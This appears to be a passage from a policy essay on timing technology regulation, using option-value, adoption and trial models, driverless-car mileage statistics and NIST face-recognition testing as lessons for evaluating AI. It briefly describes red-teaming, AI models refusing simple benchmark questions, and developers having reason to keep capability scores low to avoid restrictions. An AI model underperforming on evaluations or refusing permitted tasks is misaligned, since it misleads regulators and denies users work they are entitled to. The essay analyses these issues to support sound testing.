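| Future damage is either zero or twice the expected level | Wait | $506 million |

In the last row, a worse possible outcome makes waiting more attractive, which may be surprising. If the damage turns out to be severe, the government will have the policy from year ten onwards whether or not it waits. After year ten, the choices differ only if the damage turns out to be mild and the government regrets having paid for the policy. A wider range with the same average makes the mild case milder, which increases that regret. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". This result depends on the policy still working in year ten,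 and it might not if the technology has spread beyond control.

Being able to reverse a rule can matter as much as better information. In the two-period example, suppose the government restricts the technology at once, analyses it later for 1, and lifts the restriction if the technology is safe. If the government can then recover 90% of the 30, the expected total is 30 + 1 − 0.8 × 27 = 9.4, lower than any total in the earlier table. If it can recover nothing, the total is 31. The calculation assumes that analysts can still study the technology properly while it is restricted.

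Governments may struggle to make a rule that reversible. A 1997 law, for example, kept President Clinton from ending the speed limits on computer exports. Pindyck notes that companies that expect a policy to be reversed will put off some of the investments it calls for, so more of the cost can be recovered. Putting off those investments would presumably also delay some of the protection.

### Why the prospect of learning need not favour caution

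*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) tests whether society should be extra careful about a danger if scientists will soon know more about it. If so, this could justify the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

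In their model, a society consumes something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much it consumes in total over two periods. They compare two societies that face the same risk, but only one expects better scientific information before the second period. They ask whether that society should consume less than the other in the first period.

Better information will let the society adjust its later consumption to the true danger, which makes it better off on average and gives it less reason to make sacrifices now. But it also makes the society's future depend more on what the scientists find, and people who dislike this uncertainty will want to protect themselves in advance.

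Which effect is stronger depends on the society's utility function *v*, which describes how much it values each level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and absolute prudence, which measures how strongly people save against future risk, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. The prospect of learning reliably reduces consumption now only if

*P* > 2*A*

In the common case of constant relative risk aversion *γ*, *A* is *γ*/*x* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*x* at consumption *x*, so the condition *P* > 2*A* reduces to *γ* < 1. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of *γ* from 0.1 to 100, so we can't tell from theory alone which way the effect goes. The condition is also sufficient only for certain utility functions, for small risks, or when the damage has two possible levels.

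They also ran simulations in which the news could shift the odds of severe damage from 50:50 to as far as 70:30. With *γ* at 0.5, the prospect of such news cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When they added irreversibility, by not letting the society remove the toxic stock faster than it decays, consumption fell below 2. With *γ* at 2 and without that limit, the prospect of learning increased consumption. With the limit, the two effects worked in opposite directions, and the result depended on how much the society expected to learn.

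Economists still disagree about how widely the case for flexibility holds. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich write that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that irreversibility favours flexibility more widely than most economists recognise, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

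A government that only compares expected losses, as in the two-period example, is neutral towards risk, so the condition on prudence doesn't apply. It still has to weigh irreversible harm against irreversible rules. The whole debate is about how much risk to accept while waiting for an answer, and it gives no reason to delay looking for one.

### Spreading work over time

Research on catastrophic risks raises the same timing problem over decades. The philosopher Toby Ord asks in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) when people should do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction and similar disasters. His main reason for delay is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone may spend ten years on the wrong risk, or on a problem that other researchers would have solved anyway.

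Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. These include course setting (finding out whether the overall effort is going in the right direction), training people, improving organisations, and attracting money and researchers for later work. Some research also has to happen in stages, and adding people at the end can't fully make up for a late start, though Ord is least certain about this. Ord estimated that specific research in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, while work that attracted others or improved the general direction could be worth ten times as much.

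By this reasoning, a government should wait to measure a particular product in great detail, but start early on training testers and running rough tests of whether a suspected danger is real. Ord makes a similar exception for early specialist research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it deserve attention.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues for doing more of the specific work early, because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, only the people already working on its safety can help, so each of them matters more than if it arrives late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

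Cotton-Barratt's first model compares extra work on "AI soon", meaning roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with extra work on "AI later", meaning 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work done. The benefit of a little extra work is then proportional to 1 divided by the total. This gives

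value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*S / *p*L) × (*n*S / *n*L) × (*r*L / *r*S)

where *p* is the probability of facing each problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will eventually receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on the less likely scenario was worth about three times as much.

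The second model assumes that current work attracts more work later, so that effort on each problem keeps growing exponentially. It multiplies the ratio of probabilities by the ratio of work already done, which had a median estimate of 3. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thinks the truth lies between them.

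The inputs are very uncertain. Only five to eight people estimated each one, and combining the lowest or the highest answers in the first model gives results from 0.12 to 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion. Still, the models explain why a fairly unlikely early deadline can deserve a lot of work. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that such comparisons also need to account for how good the future would be if people avoided a catastrophe, which may differ between early and late scenarios.

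In 2014, Ord expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. Ord thinks this uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until the events are very close, so waiting for a clear forecast would leave time only for crude responses. Governments should therefore do more to prepare for an early arrival.

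But Ord would not abandon slow projects. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. The same calculation applies to a test laboratory that takes five years to build, provided it would still be useful by then.

### Holding back AI bills or acting early

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, applies option value to AI legislation, arguing that regulators hold a "real option", the right but not the obligation to act later. Passing a law gives up some of that flexibility, so a bill's immediate benefits must make up for the loss. When a technology is new and changing quickly, legislators often do better to wait and see where problems arise.

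Rinehart argues that people are still protected during a wait. The United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. Some critics say the risks are too high to wait. Rinehart replies that the existing tools are strong, that rushed state laws are a poor way to deal with speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

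Existing law strengthens the case for waiting if it reduces the harm in the meantime. In the two-period example, if it cut the early harm from 25 to 10, deferring would be the better choice until the cost of restriction reached 56, instead of 41. But Rinehart counts the flexibility lost by passing a law and omits the flexibility society loses as a technology spreads, which Pindyck's comparison also includes. If detection matters most, a government that delays legislation should spend more on early evaluation so that it can tell when to stop waiting.

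*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about rules. It argues that when harm spreads through connected systems, delay often multiplies the harm, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add up. The paper suggests that regulators could tighten safety standards when interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, indicate a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final results or a precise estimate of the risk.

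This argument applies much more to some AI systems than to others. The paper treats a system's degree of connection as central and describes systems in closed environments as less likely to cause severe harm. Early rules can also have bigger drawbacks than the extra safeguards in the paper's example, particularly if they stop useful products or are hard to repeal.

Even when harm grows rapidly, deferring can be better than acting at once, because most of the harm comes near the end. Suppose the harm in the two-period example doubles every month and reaches 100 in month 12, and that restriction always causes a loss of 30. Deferring until month 10, when the harm is 25, leads to a loss of 12, which is better than testing now. Deferring until month 11, when the harm is 50, leads to a loss of 17, which is worse than testing now. If a restriction takes three months to put into effect, the government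 has to decide by month 7 to have it working in month 10. Only about 3% of the harm has occurred by then, so officials who wait for visible damage will probably decide too late.

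## Choosing between testing and learning from use

A government learns nothing about a technology's harms just by waiting, so it has to choose how to study them. It can require tests before release, allow release to a limited number of people, or let everyone use the technology and watch what happens.

| Way of learning | What it can reveal | What it often misses | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
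| Tests before release | Direct effects that testers know to look for | Effects that depend on how people change their behaviour | Few people besides the testers |
| Limited release | Common problems in ordinary conditions | Rare failures, slow harms, effects of widespread use | Participants and the people around them |
| Full use | Rare failures and effects on society as a whole | Harms that take years to appear | Everyone, perhaps irreversibly |

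Some economists who have modelled this choice for AI recommend slower adoption and others recommend faster adoption, largely because they assume that knowledge of the harm comes from different sources.

### A reason to adopt slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be very harmful (a "disaster"), in which case some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

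Write *μ* for the probability that there will be a disaster, *λ* for the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is going to be one, and *η* for the chance that a sector gets stuck. A sector should switch only when

extra output now > *μλη* × loss from being stuck with the new technology

Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so more sectors should switch. In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors get stuck, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The equations then give the following shares.

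| Years without a disaster | Chance of a disaster still to come | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | The same, at 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

After the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes the possible disaster worse. Rapid growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. Much of the result depends on the first reason. When they hold the damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster improvement speeds up adoption, and all sectors switch much sooner.

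Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that *μ* falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this by saying that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. That seems reasonable for a country that can watch its neighbours, or for a danger that testers can reproduce. But if harm appears only when people use the technology, a society that holds back could wait 40 years and still put the chance of disaster at 20%. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and they leave the case for trying the technology in a few sectors to future work.

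### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn about a technology's harms only through its use. In the two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

Suppose that using the technology from the worked example everywhere is worth 30 in each period and that, if it is dangerous, it does 100 of harm in each period. A government that expected to learn nothing would allow it only if the chance of danger was below 30%. At 40%, allowing it in the first period has an expected loss of 10. But the government then knows whether the technology is safe, and if it is, people keep using it and gain another 30. The chance of that is 60%, so it adds 18 and brings the expected total gain to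 8, compared with zero if the government never allows the technology.

In general, if adoption is reversible, it pays to adopt when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

where *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the harm, and *δ* is the weight on the second period. (Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) Without discounting, the limit in the example rises from 30% to 46%.

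The next table shows how much of the economy should use the technology in the first period under each assumption. "Laboratory" means that researchers will have a perfect answer by the second period, no matter how many people use the technology.

| Chance of danger | No learning | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible | Use, reversible | Use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 64% |
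| 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly fits the case where adoption is irreversible and people learn from laboratory tests. Gans's case for speed is strongest when people learn from use and can reverse adoption. The source of knowledge matters even when reversibility is the same. If adoption is irreversible and the chance of danger is 25%, the government should allow no adoption when laboratory tests can show whether the technology is dangerous, but 64% adoption when only use can. An official who hears that AI adoption should speed up or slow down "so that we can learn" should therefore ask which harm the speaker has in mind and whether anyone could find it without releasing the product.

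Learning that a technology is harmful is useful only if there is an alternative to switch to. Gans notes that companies and scientists tend to concentrate on a few designs, as happened with nuclear reactors, where military criteria drove the early choices. By the time a harm appears, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace the technology, so Gans suggests public funding to keep several under development. Preparing to limit the harm can also reduce the need to learn. If preparation cut the harm in the example from 100 to 50, the technology would be worth allowing at a 40% chance of danger even if nobody expected to learn anything.

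### Trying it on some people first

In Gans's model, giving a harmful technology to 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm. If small trials are more informative than this, a government can do better by running one than by keeping the technology from everyone or exposing everyone to it.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that a trial produces information with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of users, *κ* is the number that would guarantee an answer, and *α* is less than 1. If *α* is one half and only a trial on the whole population guarantees an answer, a trial on 1% of people has a 10% chance of producing information, and a trial on 25% has a 50% chance.

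One rule derived for regulating AI systems has two stages. The regulator first compares a system's expected benefit with its expected harm to everyone, including people who don't use it. If the benefit is greater, the regulator permits full release. Otherwise it requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide between wide release and withdrawal.

The size of the trial depends on *Λ*, the ratio of the expected future gain from the information to the expected harm, net of benefits, from one more user today. With the same *α* and *κ*, the best share of the population to include is (*Λ*/2)². If *Λ* is 0.4, the trial should cover 4% of people and has a 20% chance of being informative; if *Λ* is 0.8, it should cover 16% and has a 40% chance.

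In this model, a trial that produces no information leaves the regulator's estimate unchanged, so the system stays off the market. But in Gans's model, a period without visible harm is reassuring. When a trial ends without incident, regulators can tell whether that is reassuring only if they worked out beforehand how likely the trial was to detect the harm.

The usual economic remedy for harm to others is a tax equal to the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that this tax fails here because developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who thinks the harm is unlikely expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator could correct for this if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their tax. A rule based on trial results doesn't require the regulator to know what developers believe.

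This rule achieves the best possible outcome in the 2026 model, where the developer has already designed the system. In an earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chooses how far to depart from existing systems. Under plausible conditions, developers then build riskier systems than society would want, even though the regulator controls testing and release. The trial deals with a system that already exists but doesn't fully correct developers' incentives when they design the next one.

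Developers sometimes limit a release without a rule requiring it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as the kind of trial their model predicts. The example makes voluntary trials more plausible, but it doesn't show that companies will run them often enough. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer tests voluntarily only when the danger to itself is large. At intermediate levels of risk it releases to everyone, even though society would prefer a trial.

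The rule also assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system after the first stage. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the future has no weight, so their formula gives a trial size of zero for any risky system. This seems too pessimistic for many products. A company can often withdraw a product from 1,000 users even if it could not withdraw it from a billion, and a limited release is most useful in that situation. It is much less useful if a single participant can copy the product and pass it on.

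### How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because the harm is easy to count and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. In 2013 road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they do better than human drivers.

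Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, testers need a run of miles so long that a car with rate *F* would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death:

(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Engineers would presumably change the software many times over that period, and much of the evidence would therefore be about obsolete versions.

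If anyone dies along the way, the fleet has to drive further to support the same claim. The figures below extend the calculation using the standard formula for rare events.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the 275-million-mile test. A car that causes half as many deaths as human drivers has a 78% chance of causing at least one over that distance, and even a car that is 90% safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

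Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them arrives sooner. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet that drove about 4 million miles without one would show a lower rate. Google's fleet drove 1.3 million miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries and none fatal. At human rates, that distance would produce about one reported injury and 0.014 deaths, so the record could not show whether the fleet's injury or death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

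A regulator can therefore learn about injuries from a small fleet, but not about deaths. A low injury rate suggests a low death rate but doesn't prove it, because driverless cars may crash in unfamiliar ways. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks, which could cause serious crashes that regulators couldn't predict from ordinary records of minor collisions.

The danger of collecting the evidence on public roads is fairly modest. Human drivers would kill about three people over 275 million miles. If the cars are just as deadly, driving them that far will cause no additional deaths. If they are twice as deadly, about three more people will die.

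### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Keeping driverless cars off the road also leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios from a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves.

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
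| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting therefore leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison. The researchers ran 500 scenarios, and early release saved more lives over the long term in all of them and in the near term in most. One reason is that the cars learn from experience, so a larger fleet improves faster. Waiting does nearly as well only if the cars improve quickly without widespread use, which the researchers thought implausible.

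The exact totals matter less than the direction, because the totals depend on guesses about half a century of technology and travel, and the 2020 release date has passed. RAND disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since Kalra's husband co-founded the driverless-car company Nuro, but says neither he nor the company influenced the work.

A bigger difficulty is that the scenario assumes regulators already know the cars are 10% safer when they allow wide use. Showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 22 billion miles by the significance test in *Driving to Safety*, or about 1,000 years for a fleet of 100 cars. Americans together drive that far in less than three days. Only very wide use could produce the evidence. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver.

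Regulators can avoid part of this problem by relying on injury data. By the same test, showing a 10% reduction in injuries would take a little over 300 million miles. A limited commercial service could plausibly drive that far, and it could expand as its record improved. Kalra also favours an approach between the two scenarios, partly because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all.

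### When learning from use fails

The arithmetic for cars works because the government can still act on what it learns from a fatal crash. For rare catastrophes, the first clear evidence may be the catastrophe itself. A good record also rules out much less than people tend to assume. After *n* uses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A million safe uses are compatible with one failure in every 330,000, or 3,000 failures a year if people use the technology a billion times a year. That might be acceptable if each failure ruins a document, but not if each one starts an epidemic. For dangers of that kind, people have to learn from tests, near misses, and knowledge of how the failure would happen.

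Delayed harms are a problem because an uneventful first period looks like evidence of safety. In the example with a 40% chance of danger, full use in the first period had an expected value of 8 because it was certain to reveal any harm. If it reveals harm only with probability *s*, and the government continues whenever it sees none, the expected value is 28*s* − 20. Early use is then worthwhile only if *s* is above about 71%. A one-year trial will probably not meet this condition for a harm that takes ten years to appear, however many people take part.

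A trial can also miss harm to people outside it. Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish harm to users, who can stop using a product, from harm to others, who have no such choice. Examples of the second include political polarisation and fraud. A survey of satisfied participants would find neither, so the regulator also has to collect data on non-participants. Even that may not be enough if the harm grows faster than the number of users. The model assumes that harm to others grows in proportion to the number of users, but a tool that floods public debate with false reports might do almost no harm when 1% of people use it and a great deal when half do.

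People also change their behaviour as they get used to a technology. Gans points out that laboratory tests may find only its direct effects, which can make it look safer or more harmful than it is. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once it is in general use. Generative AI may at first discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but later give them new, personalised ways to learn. Short trials have much the same weakness, because participants have little time to adapt and everyone around them still lives without the technology.

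Regulators can reduce this problem by enlarging a trial in steps and measuring again at each one. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Koh and Sanguanmoo that supports changing the limit on the number of users during a trial when regulators are unsure how companies learn. Each step has to last long enough for people to adapt, and regulators have to be able to stop before the next one.

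## Measuring performance well enough to base a rule on it

Regulators who enlarge a trial in steps need a measurement at each step that is good enough to act on. If a rule contains a number, the measurement has to be even better, because a company whose product narrowly fails will challenge how the testers got their figure. The testers have to choose a task and its conditions, a baseline for comparison, how hard to try for the best performance, how often to repeat the test, how to report the uncertainty, and when to test again. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between competing products.

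The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has dealt with these choices for longer than most testers. Its series of face recognition tests began as a Defense Department programme in 1993, and at least one state has written the results into law.

### The task and its conditions

"Face recognition" covers two tasks. In verification, the software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a database for the person in a photograph, as when police look for a suspect. In both, the software produces a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

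The software can match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a missed match). Raising the level of similarity required for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. A single "accuracy" figure therefore means little, since software could avoid all missed matches by declaring every pair a match. NIST fixes the rate of false matches, for example at 1 in 1,000, and reports how many true matches the software misses at that setting.

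Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the developers have never seen, so that they can't tune it to the test pictures. AI testing has often lacked this protection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports documented cases in which material from widely used AI tests had got into the models' training data, and recommends keeping some questions under strict access controls.

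The type of photograph matters too. A posed visa portrait is much easier to match than a picture from a badly placed camera at a border crossing, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

### Choosing a baseline

A claim that software performs "at human level" depends on which humans the testers chose. In the 2018 paper *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, a team led by NIST's Jonathon Phillips gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 184 people and four algorithms. The scores below are the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

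| People | Median score | Algorithm with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 0.93 | 2017, best (0.96) |
| People with unusual natural ability | 0.83 | 2017, second (0.85) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 | 2016 (0.76) |
| Students | 0.68 | 2015 (0.68) |

Software reached human level in 2015 if the baseline is students, and in 2017 if it is forensic examiners. The sensible baseline for a rule is the person or tool the technology would replace. If officers would use the software alongside their own judgement, testers should measure the combination. In this study, one examiner together with the best algorithm did better than either alone. If the worry is misuse, the baseline should be what the same person could do with existing tools, such as a search engine.

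The human baseline also depends on how people take the test. *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how well people answer questions about pictures, found that knowing the question while looking at the picture raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average. A model that sees the question and the picture together could look superhuman or mediocre depending on which group of people it is compared with.

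*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people answered each of the original questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and they were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that had flaws, and people scored 90.8% on the rest. This is a fair way to build a test of easy tasks, but it inflates the human baseline because the researchers chose the questions partly based on the same people's answers. Even so, the best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try.

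### How hard to try

An AI model's test results can vary greatly with how much it "thinks" before answering, by writing out intermediate steps. Many models let the user set this amount. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered every question in a group of similar questions correctly. With more thinking, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 8.0% to 44.7%. A regulator who knew only the lower figures would badly underestimate both models.

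How hard testers should push a model depends on what the rule is for. If a rule is meant to stop people from misusing a model, testers should look for the best performance a determined person could get, with tools, expert help and repeated attempts. If a model succeeds at a cyberattack in only 5% of attempts, someone who can try 50 times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. If a rule is meant to ensure a product is dependable, testers should use the product as an ordinary customer would, and a best-of-50 score would be misleading.

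Whether a developer wants a high score also depends on how the score will be used. A company selling face recognition wants a high score, so NIST can expect to receive its best software. A company whose model would face new restrictions above some level of capability benefits from a low score, and has little reason to help testers find a better method. Rules that impose such restrictions therefore need independent testers with enough time and access to search for better methods themselves.

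### Repeated runs

AI models usually include some randomness, so they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If a model is right in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that *k* runs drawn from these are all correct is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that is right five times out of six has single-try accuracy of 83%. The chance that at least one of four runs is correct is 100%, but the chance that all four are is only 5/15, or 33%.

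They also wrote each question in four versions, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the logic the same. The strictest score requires four correct runs on each version, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
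| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

These models have almost the same scores in the middle column. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 points on a single try, but by 29 when they have to be right every time. Part of the gap comes from refusals, which the researchers count as failures. Without the refusals, Opus 5.5 would score 67.4%.

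If each answer independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score of 92.4% means its errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. A tester can find such errors in advance, and an operator can keep the model away from those tasks. Occasional errors are harder to plan for, and they account for about half of the shortfall across all 18 models.

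These figures overstate how often models fail at simple requests in general, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had got wrong. They also did not ask anyone to answer a question 16 times, so there is no human baseline for consistency. All four people solved only 86 of the 136 original questions in the final set, which suggests that people would also fall well short of 100%.

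### Averages and the people they leave out

NIST found a similar problem with averages when it compared demographic groups. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. For many algorithms, false match rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Missed match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3.

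False matches on visa photographs were generally most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the cause may be the faces that developers use for training.

A factor of 100 matters because operators normally set one matching level for everybody. A gate that wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors from one group could accept 1 in 100 from another, and the overall average could still look good. But the differences between groups varied greatly from one algorithm to another, and for some identification software NIST could not detect any difference in false matches. A buyer could therefore use the results to pick a better product.

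### Reporting uncertainty

Kelly and colleagues report a consistency score of 85.8% for Gemini 4 Neon, plus or minus 5.8 points. They calculate this margin by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole question groups and recomputing the score. Treating all 544 questions as independent would make the margin too small, because four versions of one question provide less information than four unrelated questions.

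Suppose a rule requires 85% consistency. Gemini 4 Neon would pass on its reported score, but its true score could plausibly be as low as 80%. The rule therefore has to specify whether the estimate or one end of the range must meet the limit. Requiring the lower end to meet a reliability standard puts the burden of proof on the company. A rule restricting a dangerous capability would do the same if it applied as soon as the upper end reached the limit. Halving the margin of error would take about 544 question groups instead of 136, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of groups.

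The margin of error covers only uncertainty from the choice of questions. It doesn't account for mistakes in the answer key, unrealistic test conditions, or a tester who didn't try hard enough.

### When to test again

NIST's results show how long a measurement stays current. In 2010, Grother, Quinn and Phillips compared the best software from each of five dates at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

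| Year | True matches missed |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 79% |
| 1997 | 54% |
| 2002 | 20% |
| 2006 | 1% |
| 2010 | 0.3% |

Some of this improvement came from the photographs, which had much higher resolution in 2006 than in 2002. But software kept improving quickly afterwards. In NIST's 2018 identification test, which used 26.6 million photographs, the best algorithm failed in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. NIST tested every few years until 2017, then switched to a continuous programme in which developers can submit new software at any time.

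AI scores have gone out of date even faster. When Phan and colleagues (2025) published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of about 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects, the best model answered 8% correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, an average gain of about 3 points a month. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the newer model used tools and the question writers had kept only questions that models of the time failed, which made the starting score low by design. Some of the official answers are also doubtful. In 2025 the research laboratory FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. These problems don't come close to explaining a rise of 66 points.

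Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most AI tests stop distinguishing between models within years or even months, because the best models all score near the top. To compare models despite this, they use the results of models that took several tests to place all the tests on one scale. Using a similar scale, the research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. A retesting schedule based on the earlier pace would therefore have been too slow.

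Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments may be too slow for AI, and favour tests with new questions every month. Harder questions are also becoming difficult to produce. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A rule can allow for these problems by requiring a new test after a fixed period or whenever the developer releases a new version, whichever comes first. It can also name an agency that can replace the test when it stops being informative.

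### A law that uses NIST's results

Virginia did some of this in a law on police use of face recognition that took effect in July 2022. The state can approve software only if NIST has evaluated it, and the algorithm must have at least 98% "true positives" on a NIST dataset relevant to the intended use. It must also show "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors must supply NIST results every year to show that they still comply.

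This law names a tester, a limit, relevant conditions and a date for retesting, which is more than most technology rules do. But it sets a number only for missed matches, not for false matches, which can lead police to arrest the wrong person and for which NIST found the largest differences between groups. It also doesn't define "minimal" with a number. Officials can fill these gaps when they choose which of NIST's results to rely on, but two officials could make different choices and both comply with the law.

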